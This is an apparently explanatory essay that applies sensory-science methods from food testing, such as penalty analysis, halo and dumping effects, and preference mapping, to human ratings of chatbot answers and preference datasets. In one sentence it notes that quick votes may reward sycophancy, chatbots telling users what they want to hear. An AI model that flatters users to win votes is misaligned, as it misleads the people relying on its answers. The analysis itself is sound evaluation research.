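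Penalty analysis combines these answers with the liking ratings. Suppose 100 users rate a chatbot's answer on the nine-point scale and also judge its length. Sixty find the length about right and give the answer 7.5 on average. Thirty find it too long and give it 6.3, and the other ten find it too short. The penalty for being too long is 7.5 − 6.3, or 1.2 points. Multiplying by the share of users who feel that way gives the weighted penalty:

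0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36

Average liking would rise by 0.36 points if those 30 users came to like the answer as much as the 60 do and nobody else changed their mind.

In a talk to the Society of Sensory Professionals (2014), Lawless gave 0.30 as an example of a limit above which a company might reject a recipe change. For chili and basil oils, *From By-Products to Flavored Oils* (2026) instead treated an attribute as a critical target when more than 20% of people were on one side of "just about right" and their liking was more than one point lower. The chatbot answer in the example would be too long by either rule.

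Both the size of the drop in liking and the number of people affected matter. In one hummus test from the talk, people who found the flavour too strong liked the product 2.2 points less, but there were only five of them. In a test of a Greek salad with slightly less feta than usual, 42% of customers wanted more cheese, but they liked the salad only 0.25 points less than those who found the amount right. Lawless concluded that the restaurant could reduce the cheese at little risk.

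A cheese soup from the same talk was harder to fix. Of its tasters, 26% wanted more spice and liked the soup 0.59 points less than those who found it just about right, while 12% found it too spicy and liked it 1.46 points less. Weighted by group size, these penalties are about 0.15 and 0.18. Adding pepper would please the first group and annoy the second, because they have different ideal points, meaning the level of spice each likes most. The average answer could be close to "just about right" even though both groups were dissatisfied.

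Penalty analysis can also identify the wrong attribute. People may call a drink "not sweet enough" when it is actually too acidic. Similarly, a user who finds an answer too long may be annoyed that it wanders off the question, and a shorter answer that also wanders won't help. A developer could check whether length is the problem by showing other users a version with the same content in fewer words.

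The method probably suits length, formality and the number of caveats, since users can want more or less of each. It makes little sense for factual accuracy, because nobody wants a less accurate answer.

### First impressions and weeks of use

Food companies often run liking tests at a central location, where they can control how staff prepare and serve each sample. In a home-use test, people use the product at home for an extended period and usually fill in the questionnaire at the end. Home-use tests cost more and give the tester less control, but they are closer to real life. *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls* (Lee and Lee, 2021) found that people testing snacks at home preferred to eat them in the evening, outside the 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. hours typical of a central test.

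Evidence is mixed on whether home tests give more relevant results. Researchers often assume they do because they measure, in the words of *The Impact of Mood, Familiarity, Acceptability, Sensory Characteristics and Attitude*, "stabilised use rather than a first impression". *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics* cites a comparison in which testing at home changed people's liking for some products but not others. *Impacts of Utensil Conditions on Consumer Perception and Acceptance of Food Samples* describes another comparison, in which repeated tests at home and in a laboratory gave similar ratings, but the people at home ate the same quantities from the same containers, alone and at similar times. Where people test a product may matter less than how, when and how often they use it.

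### Chatbot votes as liking tests

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, resembles a central location test. Anyone can submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. Paid annotators make a similar choice, but usually about a prompt someone else wrote. *SEAL Showdown*, a ranking run by the data company Scale AI, collects votes inside a chat application. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application sometimes interrupts a conversation to offer the user two answers to their latest message, one from the model they were already using.

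The table compares these methods with a home-use test. Its entries on need and regret are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Does the rater have a real need? | How long do they look? | Would later regret show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-use test of a food | Yes, they eat it in daily life | Often days or weeks | Yes, if it comes before the final questionnaire |
| Chatbot Arena | Sometimes, though they may just be trying out the models | Until they vote | No |
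| Paid comparison | Rarely, since the prompt is usually someone else's | Until they finish the task | No |
| SEAL Showdown | Often, since the vote comes during their own conversation | Until they vote | No, unless someone asks them again |

The last column matters more for chatbots than for most foods. Someone who tastes a soup has already had most of the experience being tested. But the patient who preferred a short, calm answer about a cough would vote soon after reading it. If the missing warning sign turned out to matter three weeks later, the vote could already be in the training data. Quick votes may also favour sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

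A developer could run something like a home-use test by giving each user one model for several weeks and asking at the end how well it had worked for them. This would produce far fewer data points than voting, and complaints would be harder to trace to particular answers. The test would also miss errors that users never discovered.

Showdown comes closest to recruiting consumers in the food tester's sense. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the votes, so few were becoming professional raters. They also had some reason to choose carefully, since the conversation continued from the answer they chose. But 88.6% had a college degree and their median age was 31, so they may not represent chatbot users in general. They could also skip a comparison before seeing the answers, and people in a hurry may have done so more often.

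Showdown lets users answer "both good" or "both bad", which a simple preference test doesn't. The ranking formula counts every tie as half a win for each model, so two excellent answers have the same effect on the scores as two useless ones. A developer who wanted to know whether users were satisfied would have to check the users' original responses.

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names, just as food testers label their samples with three-digit codes. Companies can still choose which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, and the highest would on average be about two standard errors too high.

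Companies can also learn from the arena's data what its voters like, and could adjust their models to suit them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. In its experiments, access to more arena data improved performance by up to 112% on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. "Persuasive" may be too strong, since voters can often recognise a good answer. But the second half of the criticism seems right, because a vote on one exchange can't show how someone would feel after relying on the model for a month.

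### Ratings and comparisons can disagree

AI developers have largely moved from single ratings to paired comparisons, the reverse of the Army's change. It's easier to say which of two poems about roses in the style of Shakespeare is better than to say whether one of them deserves a 5 or a 6. If both methods measured the same liking, developers could choose between them mostly on convenience.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and direct comparisons give the same preferences, using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared the same answers in pairs. If one answer got a 5 and the other a 4, the ratings implied a preference for the first. In about 60% of 500 human comparisons, this implied preference didn't match the direct choice.

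Most disagreements between the ratings and the direct comparison involved a tie. In about 45% of comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two methods favoured opposite answers in only about 14% of comparisons. Still, when both methods gave a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Some of the mismatch may have come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one annotator's choice matched the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is about 63%. The two formats disagreed about as much as annotators did within one format, so the 60% figure alone is not enough to show that the format changed anyone's judgment.

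The next experiment provides better evidence. It trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers singly, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively, too close to show which reward model was better. A company choosing between the two training methods could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on whether its testers compared answers or rated them singly.

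Food researchers have also found that the rating format affects results. In *Complementary evaluation approaches for sensory acceptance* (2025), 180 consumers tried six varieties of cucumber. Their single liking ratings shifted with tasting order, but order made no significant difference when they rated their satisfaction with each variety alongside a reference sample. A reference seems to steady people's judgment, which favours comparing answers in pairs. However, the result then depends on the reference, and a chatbot user normally sees only one answer.

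### How often annotators split

Even with the format fixed, people often disagree about the same pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual votes that developers had previously published only in combined form. Annotators split on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, and on 24% of those in HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer separately. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

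The lower figure for HelpSteer2 doesn't necessarily mean its annotators had more similar tastes. The two datasets contain different answers, and HelpSteer2's preferences come from subtracting one answer's score from the other's, so an annotator who gave both answers a 4 counts as having no preference.

A split among so few people is also weak evidence about users in general. If 90% of users prefer answer A and ties aren't allowed, four randomly chosen annotators will still split 34% of the time. If only 70% prefer A, the four will be unanimous about a quarter of the time, making the pair look uncontroversial. A food tester would want at least 60 people before drawing conclusions about a single pair. AI developers have a reason to use fewer, since a reward model learns from patterns across thousands of pairs. But this works only if training preserves the disagreement among annotators, and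 Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed.

The researchers also read samples of the disputed pairs to work out why annotators disagreed. Length was the most common reason, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors contributed to 14% and 24%. These reasons are the researchers' interpretations, since they didn't interview the annotators. A just-about-right question would have been more direct, because each annotator could have marked the longer answer as too long or the shorter one as too short. But ASTM warns that people may use such questions to justify a choice they have already made.

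## What happens when one person supplies both ratings

A developer can save money by having the same annotator score two answers on attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness, then choose the better one overall. Food testers are wary of combining these tasks because the two kinds of rating can distort each other. How much tasters like a product can affect every attribute score they give it (the halo effect), and if they notice something the questionnaire has no scale for, they can record it on another scale (dumping). Asking about separate attributes can also change how much people say they like the product.

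### Halo

*Effect of Serving Plate Types and Color Cues on Liking* describes halo as a common error among untrained panelists, and couldn't rule it out in its own results. Its 83 consumers rated two commercial cheese-flavoured tortilla chips that differed in more than colour. The ratings would look the same whether a chip's colour made it seem crunchier or people who liked the chip scored it higher on everything, including crunchiness.

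Having one person supply both ratings matters most when an analyst uses them to estimate attribute weights. Suppose 100 people read the same chatbot answer. Half rate it 8 out of 9 for liking and 4 out of 5 for accuracy, and the other half rate it 4 and 2. In a regression, each extra point of accuracy would appear to add two points of liking, even though everyone read the same text. Some of the readers who gave low scores may have spotted an error, but others may have disliked the tone and marked the answer down on every scale. If a separate panel had scored accuracy, all 100 readers would have the same accuracy score, and the analyst would see that this answer alone can't show how much accuracy affects liking.

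Halo is hard to measure because good qualities often go together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between trained human raters' scores for different traits of an essay, but good writers usually do well on several traits, so these correlations alone aren't evidence of halo. The audit therefore used a statistical model to predict each score and checked whether the differences between a rater's actual and predicted scores were still correlated. For one group of raters, this leftover correlation was only 0.00 to 0.07.

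But the leftover correlation depends heavily on how the analyst fits the model. Across both groups of human raters in the audit, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model used human scores alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the model used the same human scores plus scores from AI judges. Halo figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same scales and the same model.

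### Dumping

The standard demonstration of dumping uses a sweet drink with an added aroma. Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, gave panelists one drink with a sweetener and a flavouring and another with only the sweetener. The panelists rated each drink repeatedly over 90 seconds. In some sessions they had only a sweetness scale, and in others they also had a flavour scale.

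The flavouring raised sweetness ratings more when sweetness was the only scale than when panelists also rated flavour. Panelists who noticed the aroma but had nowhere to record it seem to have reported it as extra sweetness. The smaller rise with two scales may be a real effect of smell on taste. Using both scales in an earlier session didn't reduce the effect, so panelists who knew the difference between flavour and sweetness still needed the flavour scale in front of them.

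Extra scales can also distort ratings. In one experiment, panelists rated plain sugar solution as less sweet when they also had a flavour scale, though the solution contained no flavouring. Clark and Lawless suggest the panelists may have wrongly divided one sensation between two scales. A panel leader therefore can't prevent dumping just by adding every scale that might be useful.

Researchers sometimes can't tell whether dumping has affected their results. *Effects of Visual Priming on Taste-Odor Interaction* found that people rated sugar solutions as sweeter after seeing certain pictures. It lists the small number of scales among its limitations, because participants may have noticed differences they had no scale to rate.

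Alignment datasets seem just as open to dumping, although this is an inference from the results with drinks. If annotators have scales for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, someone irritated by padding can record it only by lowering one of those scores, most likely helpfulness. The helpfulness scores would then partly reflect length. An unnecessary scale could cause the opposite problem, because annotators who have to compare two bread recipes for harmlessness may feel they ought to find a difference.

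### Attribute questions that change the liking score

In *Hedonic response sensitivity to variations in the evaluation task and culinary preparation*, Galiñanes Plaza, Saulais and Delarue (2022) tested 473 diners in a university cafeteria in Lyon. The researchers approached the diners at the checkout, after they had chosen and paid for their lunch. The diners rated how much they liked a Margherita pizza (273 diners) or bread (200 diners) on a scale from 0 to 10. About half answered only this question. The rest also rated the strength of five attributes, which for pizza were tomato flavour, saltiness, fattiness, cheese flavour and softness.

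The kitchen served a different pizza on each of three days, a week apart, and the researchers handed out both questionnaires at random each day.

| Pizza | Liking question only | Liking and attributes | Effect of the attribute questions on liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade | 39 diners | 48 diners | Lower |
| Homemade sauce on ready-made dough | 43 diners | 43 diners | No significant change |
| Ready-made | 55 diners | 45 diners | No significant change |

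Adding attribute questions changed which pizza scored highest. Diners who answered only the liking question put the homemade pizza first and the ready-made one last. Those who also rated attributes liked the pizza with homemade sauce on ready-made dough significantly more than the other two.

Still, this result comes from one of three pizzas, with fewer than 50 people in each group. The attribute questions made no significant difference when averaged over all the pizzas, or for bread. The ranking also can't separate differences between the pizzas from differences between the days. For example, diners felt they had queued longer on the day of the ready-made pizza. The lower score for the homemade pizza is better evidence because diners on the same day were randomly assigned to the questionnaires.

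It is also odd that the attribute questions had any effect, because they came after the liking question. Diners filled in the sheet while eating, so perhaps they read ahead or went back and changed their liking rating. Putting the liking question first is a common precaution, but it may not protect that rating if people can see the whole page. Order still seems to matter, since people tend to be less critical of a product when the liking question comes before the attribute questions, especially if they dislike the product.

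Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues modelled their study on an experiment by Prescott and coworkers, in which people liked a tea drink less when they also rated its attributes. Prescott's explanation is that attribute questions make people analyse a product, whereas liking normally comes from taking it in as a whole. But Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues also cite three studies in which the question format made no difference to liking, so the effect may not appear in every test.

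If the explanation is right, annotators who fill in several scales before voting are in a different frame of mind from ordinary users. Galiñanes Plaza, Delarue and Saulais (2019), in *The pursuit of ecological validity through contextual methodologies*, argue that an experiment applies to everyday life only if its task is relevant there. Hardly anyone scores a chatbot for truthfulness before deciding whether they like its answer. This mismatch is a reason to drop the attribute questions when people are rating pizza, but the case is less clear for medical advice, where a truthfulness question might prompt an annotator to check a claim they would otherwise have accepted. Their vote would then be less typical of users but probably better.

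### Swapping raters' scores in MultiPref

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, lets researchers see how closely a person's attribute ratings match their overall preference. Two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each comparison. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), all four worked independently and recorded which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, as well as which they preferred overall.

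Pan, Xia and colleagues audited these ratings in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (November 2026). They used a fixed rule to predict a rater's overall choice from attribute scores. Under this rule, an answer wins if it is better on at least one of the three attributes and worse on none. If one answer is more helpful and the other more truthful, the rule doesn't predict a winner, and they excluded the case. They first applied the rule to each rater's own scores, then to scores other people had given the same pair, and both times they tried to predict the original rater's overall choice.

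The table shows how often the rule picked the answer the rater had rejected. Each column includes only the choices where every set of scores in that column produced a winner.

| Whose attribute scores the rule used | Wrong out of 2,707 choices | Wrong out of 2,175 choices |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 16 (0.6%) | 12 (0.6%) |
| One other rater's | Not tested | 651 (29.9%) |
| The average of the three other raters' | 780 (28.8%) | 590 (27.1%) |

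Of the 80 people with enough ratings to include, 73 had a lower error rate with their own scores, and the other seven had the same rate with both. The gap also appeared in the test with one other rater, so averaging didn't create it.

The audit doesn't establish how much of the 28-point gap between 0.6% and 28.8% comes from a halo effect, because raters could match their own choices this well without one. "Helpful" is close to "better overall", so a rater who gives the same verdict on both may be answering one question twice. Truthfulness and harmlessness could then tie in many pairs and leave helpfulness to decide. In 3,269 of the 3,515 cases (93%) where a rater preferred one answer, that rater's own scores produced a winner, so their attribute ratings seldom favored opposite answers. HUMAINE, another dataset in the audit, has four criteria and shows the same pattern, with the rule contradicting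 the overall choice in 0.9% of cases.

The 28.8% also has a fairly ordinary explanation. Raters' scores nearly always match their own choices, so replacing one person's scores with another's is almost the same as replacing the first person's vote, and people often vote differently. Zhang and colleagues found that MultiPref's four annotators split on 39% of pairs. On those pairs, two annotators picked at random will disagree half the time if the split is three to one, and two thirds of the time if it is two to two. Ignoring ties, two annotators therefore prefer opposite answers on roughly 20% to 26% of all pairs. This crude estimate is close enough to 29.9% to suggest that most of the gap reflects disagreement over which answer is better.

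The reason the attribute scores follow that disagreement remains unknown. Differences in how much people care about each attribute can't explain it. If two raters agreed that answer A was more helpful and no worse otherwise, both should choose A, whatever weight they gave to helpfulness. So either they perceived the answers differently, or something else affected their scores.

Suppose one rater prefers a short answer and scores it as more truthful, while another prefers a long answer and scores it as more truthful. The second rater may have missed a false claim in the long answer, which would be a real difference in perception. Or both raters may have been unable to tell which answer was more truthful and favoured the one they already liked, which would be halo. Or one of them may have scored the long answer as more helpful because there was no scale for thoroughness, which would be dumping.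 Each of these would produce the pattern in the audit, so halo could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the 28 points.

To narrow this down, a new experiment could have annotators score the attributes first and choose between the answers some weeks later, when they had forgotten their scores. If their choices contradicted their scores much more than 0.6% of the time, and more often than people normally contradict themselves when repeating a choice, halo would likely explain the 0.6% rate. Developers could also plant a false statement in one of two answers and check whether people who prefer that answer for its style also rate it as more truthful. The audit couldn't do either because it reanalysed existing ratings.

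### Crowd and expert ratings of empathy

One way to see whether people perceive attributes differently is to collect attribute ratings without asking for an overall choice. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Raters answered 21 questions from four published or new sets, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or made the other person feel understood, but were not asked which reply they preferred. Three experts gave 3,150 ratings in total, and crowdworkers gave 2,844.

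The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text. On a version of kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.77 for practical advice and 0.69 for encouraging the other person to elaborate, but only 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. Kumar and colleagues think agreement is lower on such questions because raters have to guess what the supporter intended and how the listener felt.

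Crowdworkers' ratings were less reliable, and the crowd didn't have trouble with the same questions as the experts. The more the experts agreed with one another on a question, the more an AI model tended to agree with them, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two levels of agreement across the 21 questions. For the crowd, the correlation was 0.17, so a question clear enough for experts to agree on was not necessarily one where the crowd agreed with them. A developer therefore can't assume that a scale that works with experts will also work with lay annotators.

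The experts' answers to some questions also overlapped heavily. For all three questions in one set and eight of the nine in another, the other ratings in the set predicted more than 90% of the variation in the experts' answers. (This is equivalent to a variance inflation factor above 10; the factor is 1 divided by the unexplained share of the variation.) The set of nine asks separately whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. A taste panel would have merged most of these before scoring. The overlap is harder to justify in the set of three, which asks about empathy, relevance and fluency, because a reply can be fluent without being empathetic. Perhaps the better replies were better in all three ways, or perhaps expertise doesn't prevent halo effects when the scales are vague.

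### Two readings of SummEval

SummEval has become the main test case for comparing expert and crowd ratings because it keeps them separate. It contains 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 AI systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. SummEval found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings. It also reported a halo effect among the crowdworkers, whose ratings "tend to be similar across quality dimensions even when distinctions exist".

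Two papers from November 2026 give that halo different weight. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the crowd rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts separated them. They use this contrast to ask which group an AI judge resembles, and they treat the experts' ratings as correct. On this reading, the crowd's four attribute scores mostly reflect a single overall judgment.

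Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, accepts that there is some halo effect but argues that it is far too weak to explain why the groups disagree. The average correlation between criteria was 0.543 for the crowd and 0.438 for the experts. Squaring these gives the share of variation two criteria have in common, about 29% and 19%. The crowd separated the criteria less than the experts did, but these figures seem too low to say it used them "almost interchangeably".

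Narayanan also tested the halo explanation. If the crowd was recording a general impression of each summary, their scores should match the experts' overall score, even if they missed the differences between criteria. The correlation between the two groups' overall scores was 0.068. Comparing the crowd's score on a criterion with the experts' overall score, instead of the experts' score on the same criterion, changed the correlation by −0.023 to 0.044.

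The crowdworkers weren't answering at random either. The correlation between one crowdworker's scores and the average of the other four was 0.61 to 0.63, but they were agreeing about something other than what the experts were judging. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in expert scores and about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings therefore wouldn't help a developer choose the best system.

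Narayanan's test can detect a halo effect only if the crowd's general impression resembles that of the experts. The news article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores. A crowdworker who found a story dull or upsetting might have marked down every summary of it on all four criteria. This would be a halo effect, but it would have almost no correlation with the experts' overall score. The test therefore rules out only a halo based on the quality that experts saw. However, the article accounts for only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed on, and Narayanan leaves the cause open.

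The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Haldar and colleagues describe how the crowd's four scores relate to each other, while Narayanan explains why those scores don't match the experts'. The crowd's scores can show more halo than the experts' without halo causing the mismatch. For someone estimating attribute weights, the mismatch is the bigger worry. More careful instructions might get crowdworkers to separate fluency from relevance, but the separate scores could still have nothing to do with what experts mean by those words.

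Haldar and colleagues report agreement of −0.39 between crowd and experts on fluency, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The figure is probably this low because one group gave higher scores than the other throughout, which lowers alpha. It is not good evidence that the crowd preferred the clumsier summaries, since Narayanan's correlation for fluency is 0.052 and a reversed ranking would have made it clearly negative.

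The experts' ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In the first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.413 compared with 0.492, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' alpha rose to 0.713 in a second round, when they could see one another's earlier scores. This round was somewhat like a calibration session, but it may also have led some experts to give in to the majority. Part of the difference between "experts" and "crowd" in SummEval could come from this extra round.

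### The case for letting consumers describe products

Sensory scientists have long debated whether only trained panels should describe products. In *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* (2017), Gastón Ares and Paula Varela argue that consumers can describe products well enough for many purposes, provided that the method is simple, there are enough people and the products differ noticeably. Simple methods, such as ticking words that apply to a sample or sorting samples by similarity, don't require consumers to share a numerical scale. With enough people, individual quirks partly cancel out. Trained panels keep their advantage when differences between products are small.

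Matthew McSweeney, who directs a sensory research centre at Acadia University in Canada, cites Ares and Varela's point that such methods can suit panelists with different amounts of training. His team tested this with seven white wines from Nova Scotia, serving one of them twice without telling the participants. The participants were 11 trained panelists, 17 people who had used the method before, 82 ordinary consumers and 12 wine experts. They placed similar wines close together on a sheet, then wrote descriptive words beside each.

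The team compared the groups' maps using the RV coefficient, which is 1 when two maps have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. People who had used the method before produced a map close to the trained panel's, at 0.768, while consumers reached 0.275 and wine experts only 0.156. Practice with the task seems to have mattered more than knowledge of wine, which supports part of Ares and Varela's case, since a few practice sessions cost much less than a full training programme. But the consumers, unlike the other three groups, also failed the basic check of placing the two glasses of the same wine near each other.

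Seven white wines from one region are a hard test for novices, and under Ares and Varela's conditions, a poor result would be expected if the wines were very similar. The Lyon pizzas were probably easier to tell apart. Untrained diners gave the three pizzas significantly different scores for tomato flavour, cheese flavour and softness, and similar scores for salt and fat. The tomato scores may not show competent description, because two of the pizzas had the same homemade sauce, yet diners scored one 5.96 for tomato flavour and the other 4.53. The dough may have changed how the sauce tasted, the sauce may have varied between batches, or diners may have been describing something other than tomato. A trained panel with a reference sauce could have checked whether the tomato flavour differed.

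Chatbot answers to the same prompt often differ as obviously as the pizzas, so lay readers could probably describe their length, formality or friendliness. To avoid halo, though, the people who describe the answers should not also choose between them. A developer could ask 80 users to describe a set of answers and a different 80 which they prefer. This costs more than asking 80 people for both, but less than training a panel, and it would stop one reader's liking for an answer from raising both of that reader's ratings. A general impression could still influence the descriptions, especially if both groups like the same things. The method also wouldn't work for attributes that lay readers can't perceive. If an answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction that none of the 80 has heard of, their average completeness score won't reflect the omission.

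## External preference mapping step by step

When one group describes a set of answers and another rates how much it likes them, a developer has to connect the two sets of ratings. Food companies do this with external preference mapping, which regresses consumers' liking on the products' measured attributes. The resulting map places similar products close together and shows either the direction in which each consumer's liking increases or the point where it is highest. The method is called "external" because the products' positions come from data other than the liking ratings, usually from a trained panel.

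### From two tables to a map

The method starts with two tables that have one row per product. In the first, each column is an attribute and each cell holds the panel's average score. In the second, each column is a consumer and each cell holds that person's liking rating. XLSTAT's *Preference Mapping in Excel tutorial*, a guide to a statistics add-in, uses 10 potato crisps, 11 attributes and 99 consumers. Its liking ratings come from a 1992 article, but its attribute scores are simulated, so the example illustrates the procedure and its results are not evidence about real crisps.

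The analyst first condenses the 11 attributes using principal component analysis, because a regression of liking on all 11 would have enough coefficients to fit any ratings of the 10 products perfectly, even random ones. The first component is the weighted sum of attributes on which the products differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. A product's values on the components are its coordinates on the map.

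Suppose a panel scores chatbot answers for length and for number of useful facts, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. Once both are on a common scale, the first component is essentially their sum, or how much material an answer contains, and it accounts for 90% of the variation. The second is their difference, which is high for answers that are long for the number of facts they offer, and it accounts for the other 10%. An analyst who keeps only the first component discards this measure of padding, which may be what users dislike most. This can happen because the analysis ranks components by how much the answers differ, without using any data on liking.

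Most analysts keep two components because two can be plotted on a flat map. In the crisps example, they account for 69.3% of the variation in the attributes. *Consumer Preference of Traditional Korean Soy Sauce (Ganjang)* maps 36 soy sauces with two components that account for only 51.3%, so the map omits nearly half of the variation in the attribute scores.

The last step is a separate regression for each consumer, or for each group of similar consumers:

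OL = a0 + a1 PC1 + a2 PC2

OL is overall liking, and PC1 and PC2 are the product's coordinates. The analyst draws a1 and a2 as an arrow from the centre of the map. The further a product lies in the arrow's direction, the more that person should like it.

### Starting from liking alone

Internal preference mapping reverses the order. The analyst first runs the principal component analysis on the liking table, so two products end up close together if the same people like them, whether or not they taste alike. The analyst can then use any attribute scores to help explain the pattern. *ConsumerCheck* (2022), which describes software for both methods, treats the two methods as the same kind of regression with the tables swapped.

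*Understanding Methods for Internal and External Preference Mapping and Clustering* (Yenket, 2011) describes an internal map of apples that captured 39.5% of the variation in liking. People tended to favour Royal Gala and Braeburn, which were harder, sweeter and more acidic. An internal map can reveal a division in taste even if nobody measured its cause. An external map can't, but it gives a product developer attributes to adjust. A review that Yenket cites recommends internal maps to marketers looking for new products and external maps to food technologists working on recipes.

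Partial least squares regression is a compromise that chooses components by how well they connect the two tables. In a study of 20 fragrances, also described by Yenket, it captured 61% of the variation in liking but 37% of the variation in the attributes. The method would help with the padding problem, since a small difference between products can still appear on the map if it goes with a large difference in liking.

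A company with chatbot votes but no attribute scores has to start from the votes. *Mapping Hedonic Data* (Ennis and Ennis, 2013) includes a related family of methods called unfolding, which estimate the products' positions and people's ideal points together. Ennis and Ennis advise choosing among all these methods by asking what process produced the liking data. If people judge a product by its distance from an ideal, a map made only of arrows will misrepresent their preferences.

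### Carroll's four models

An arrow implies that if some salt is good, more is always better. As *Subjective Evaluation of Forms in an Immersive Environment* (2007) points out, the preferred level is then infinite. J. D. Carroll's version of external mapping, published in 1972, allows for curves as well:

OL = a0 + Σ a_i PC_i + Σ b_i PC_i² + Σ c_ij PC_i PC_j

The a terms are slopes, the b terms bend the surface, and the c terms let the effect of one component depend on the level of another. Carroll's four models differ in which of these terms they include.

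| Model | Restriction | Coefficients with two components | Shape of liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | All b and c are zero | 3 | A slope that never levels off |
| Circular | All b are equal; all c are zero | 4 | A round hill or hollow |
| Elliptical | The b can differ; all c are zero | 5 | An oval hill or hollow, or a saddle |
| Quadratic | None | 6 | The same shapes as elliptical, but tilted |

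In the circular and elliptical models, the centre of the surface is at −a_i / (2b_i) on each component. If every b is negative, liking falls in all directions from the centre, which is an ideal point. If every b is positive, the centre is an anti-ideal point, the combination the person likes least. If the signs are mixed, the surface is a saddle, which rises in one direction and falls in another, so it has no best combination. In the quadratic model, the c term can also create a saddle. With two components, the surface is a hill only if both b are negative and 4 × b1 × b2 is greater than c12².

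XLSTAT chooses between the models with an F-test, which checks whether the extra coefficients reduce the error by more than chance would. For the crisps, the tutorial first sorted the 99 consumers into nine clusters. The vector model worked best for seven of them. Of the other two, one had an anti-ideal point and the other had a saddle, so no cluster had an ideal point. The chosen models were statistically significant for only four of the nine clusters, and even that count may be too high, because picking the best of four models makes a chance fit more likely.

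Ten products are few for a model with six coefficients. *Liking Product Landscape* (Sánchez, Domínguez-Soberanes and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts seldom use elliptical and quadratic models because these models are often hard to interpret. It also cites work that reduced the error by keeping more components, but that adds coefficients without adding products. With three components, the quadratic model has 10 coefficients, as many as there are crisps.

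### A worked example with five answers

Suppose a panel scores five answers to the same question for detail, and the answers receive −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with 0 as the middle of the range. One group of users then rates the answers on the nine-point liking scale. Principal component analysis is unnecessary with a single attribute, so detail takes the place of PC1.

The average rating is 5.5. To get the slope of the best straight line, multiply each detail score by its liking rating, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared detail scores. This gives 10/10, or 1, so the line is:

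liking = 5.5 + x

Its R² is about 0.74, meaning that it accounts for 74% of the variation in liking. Many researchers would be happy with that. But the line is too low in the middle and too high at both ends, which suggests a curve. Adding a squared term gives:

liking = 6.5 + x − 0.5x²

This fits all five ratings exactly, which would never happen with real ratings. It peaks at x = −1 / (2 × −0.5) = 1.

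| Detail | First group's liking | Straight line | Curve | Second group's liking | Average of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | Not tested | 8.5 | 5 | Not tested | Not tested |

The two models differ by at most one point within the tested range, but outside it, at x = 3, the line predicts 8.5 and the curve predicts 5. A developer who trusted the line would keep adding detail long after users had started to find it tiresome.

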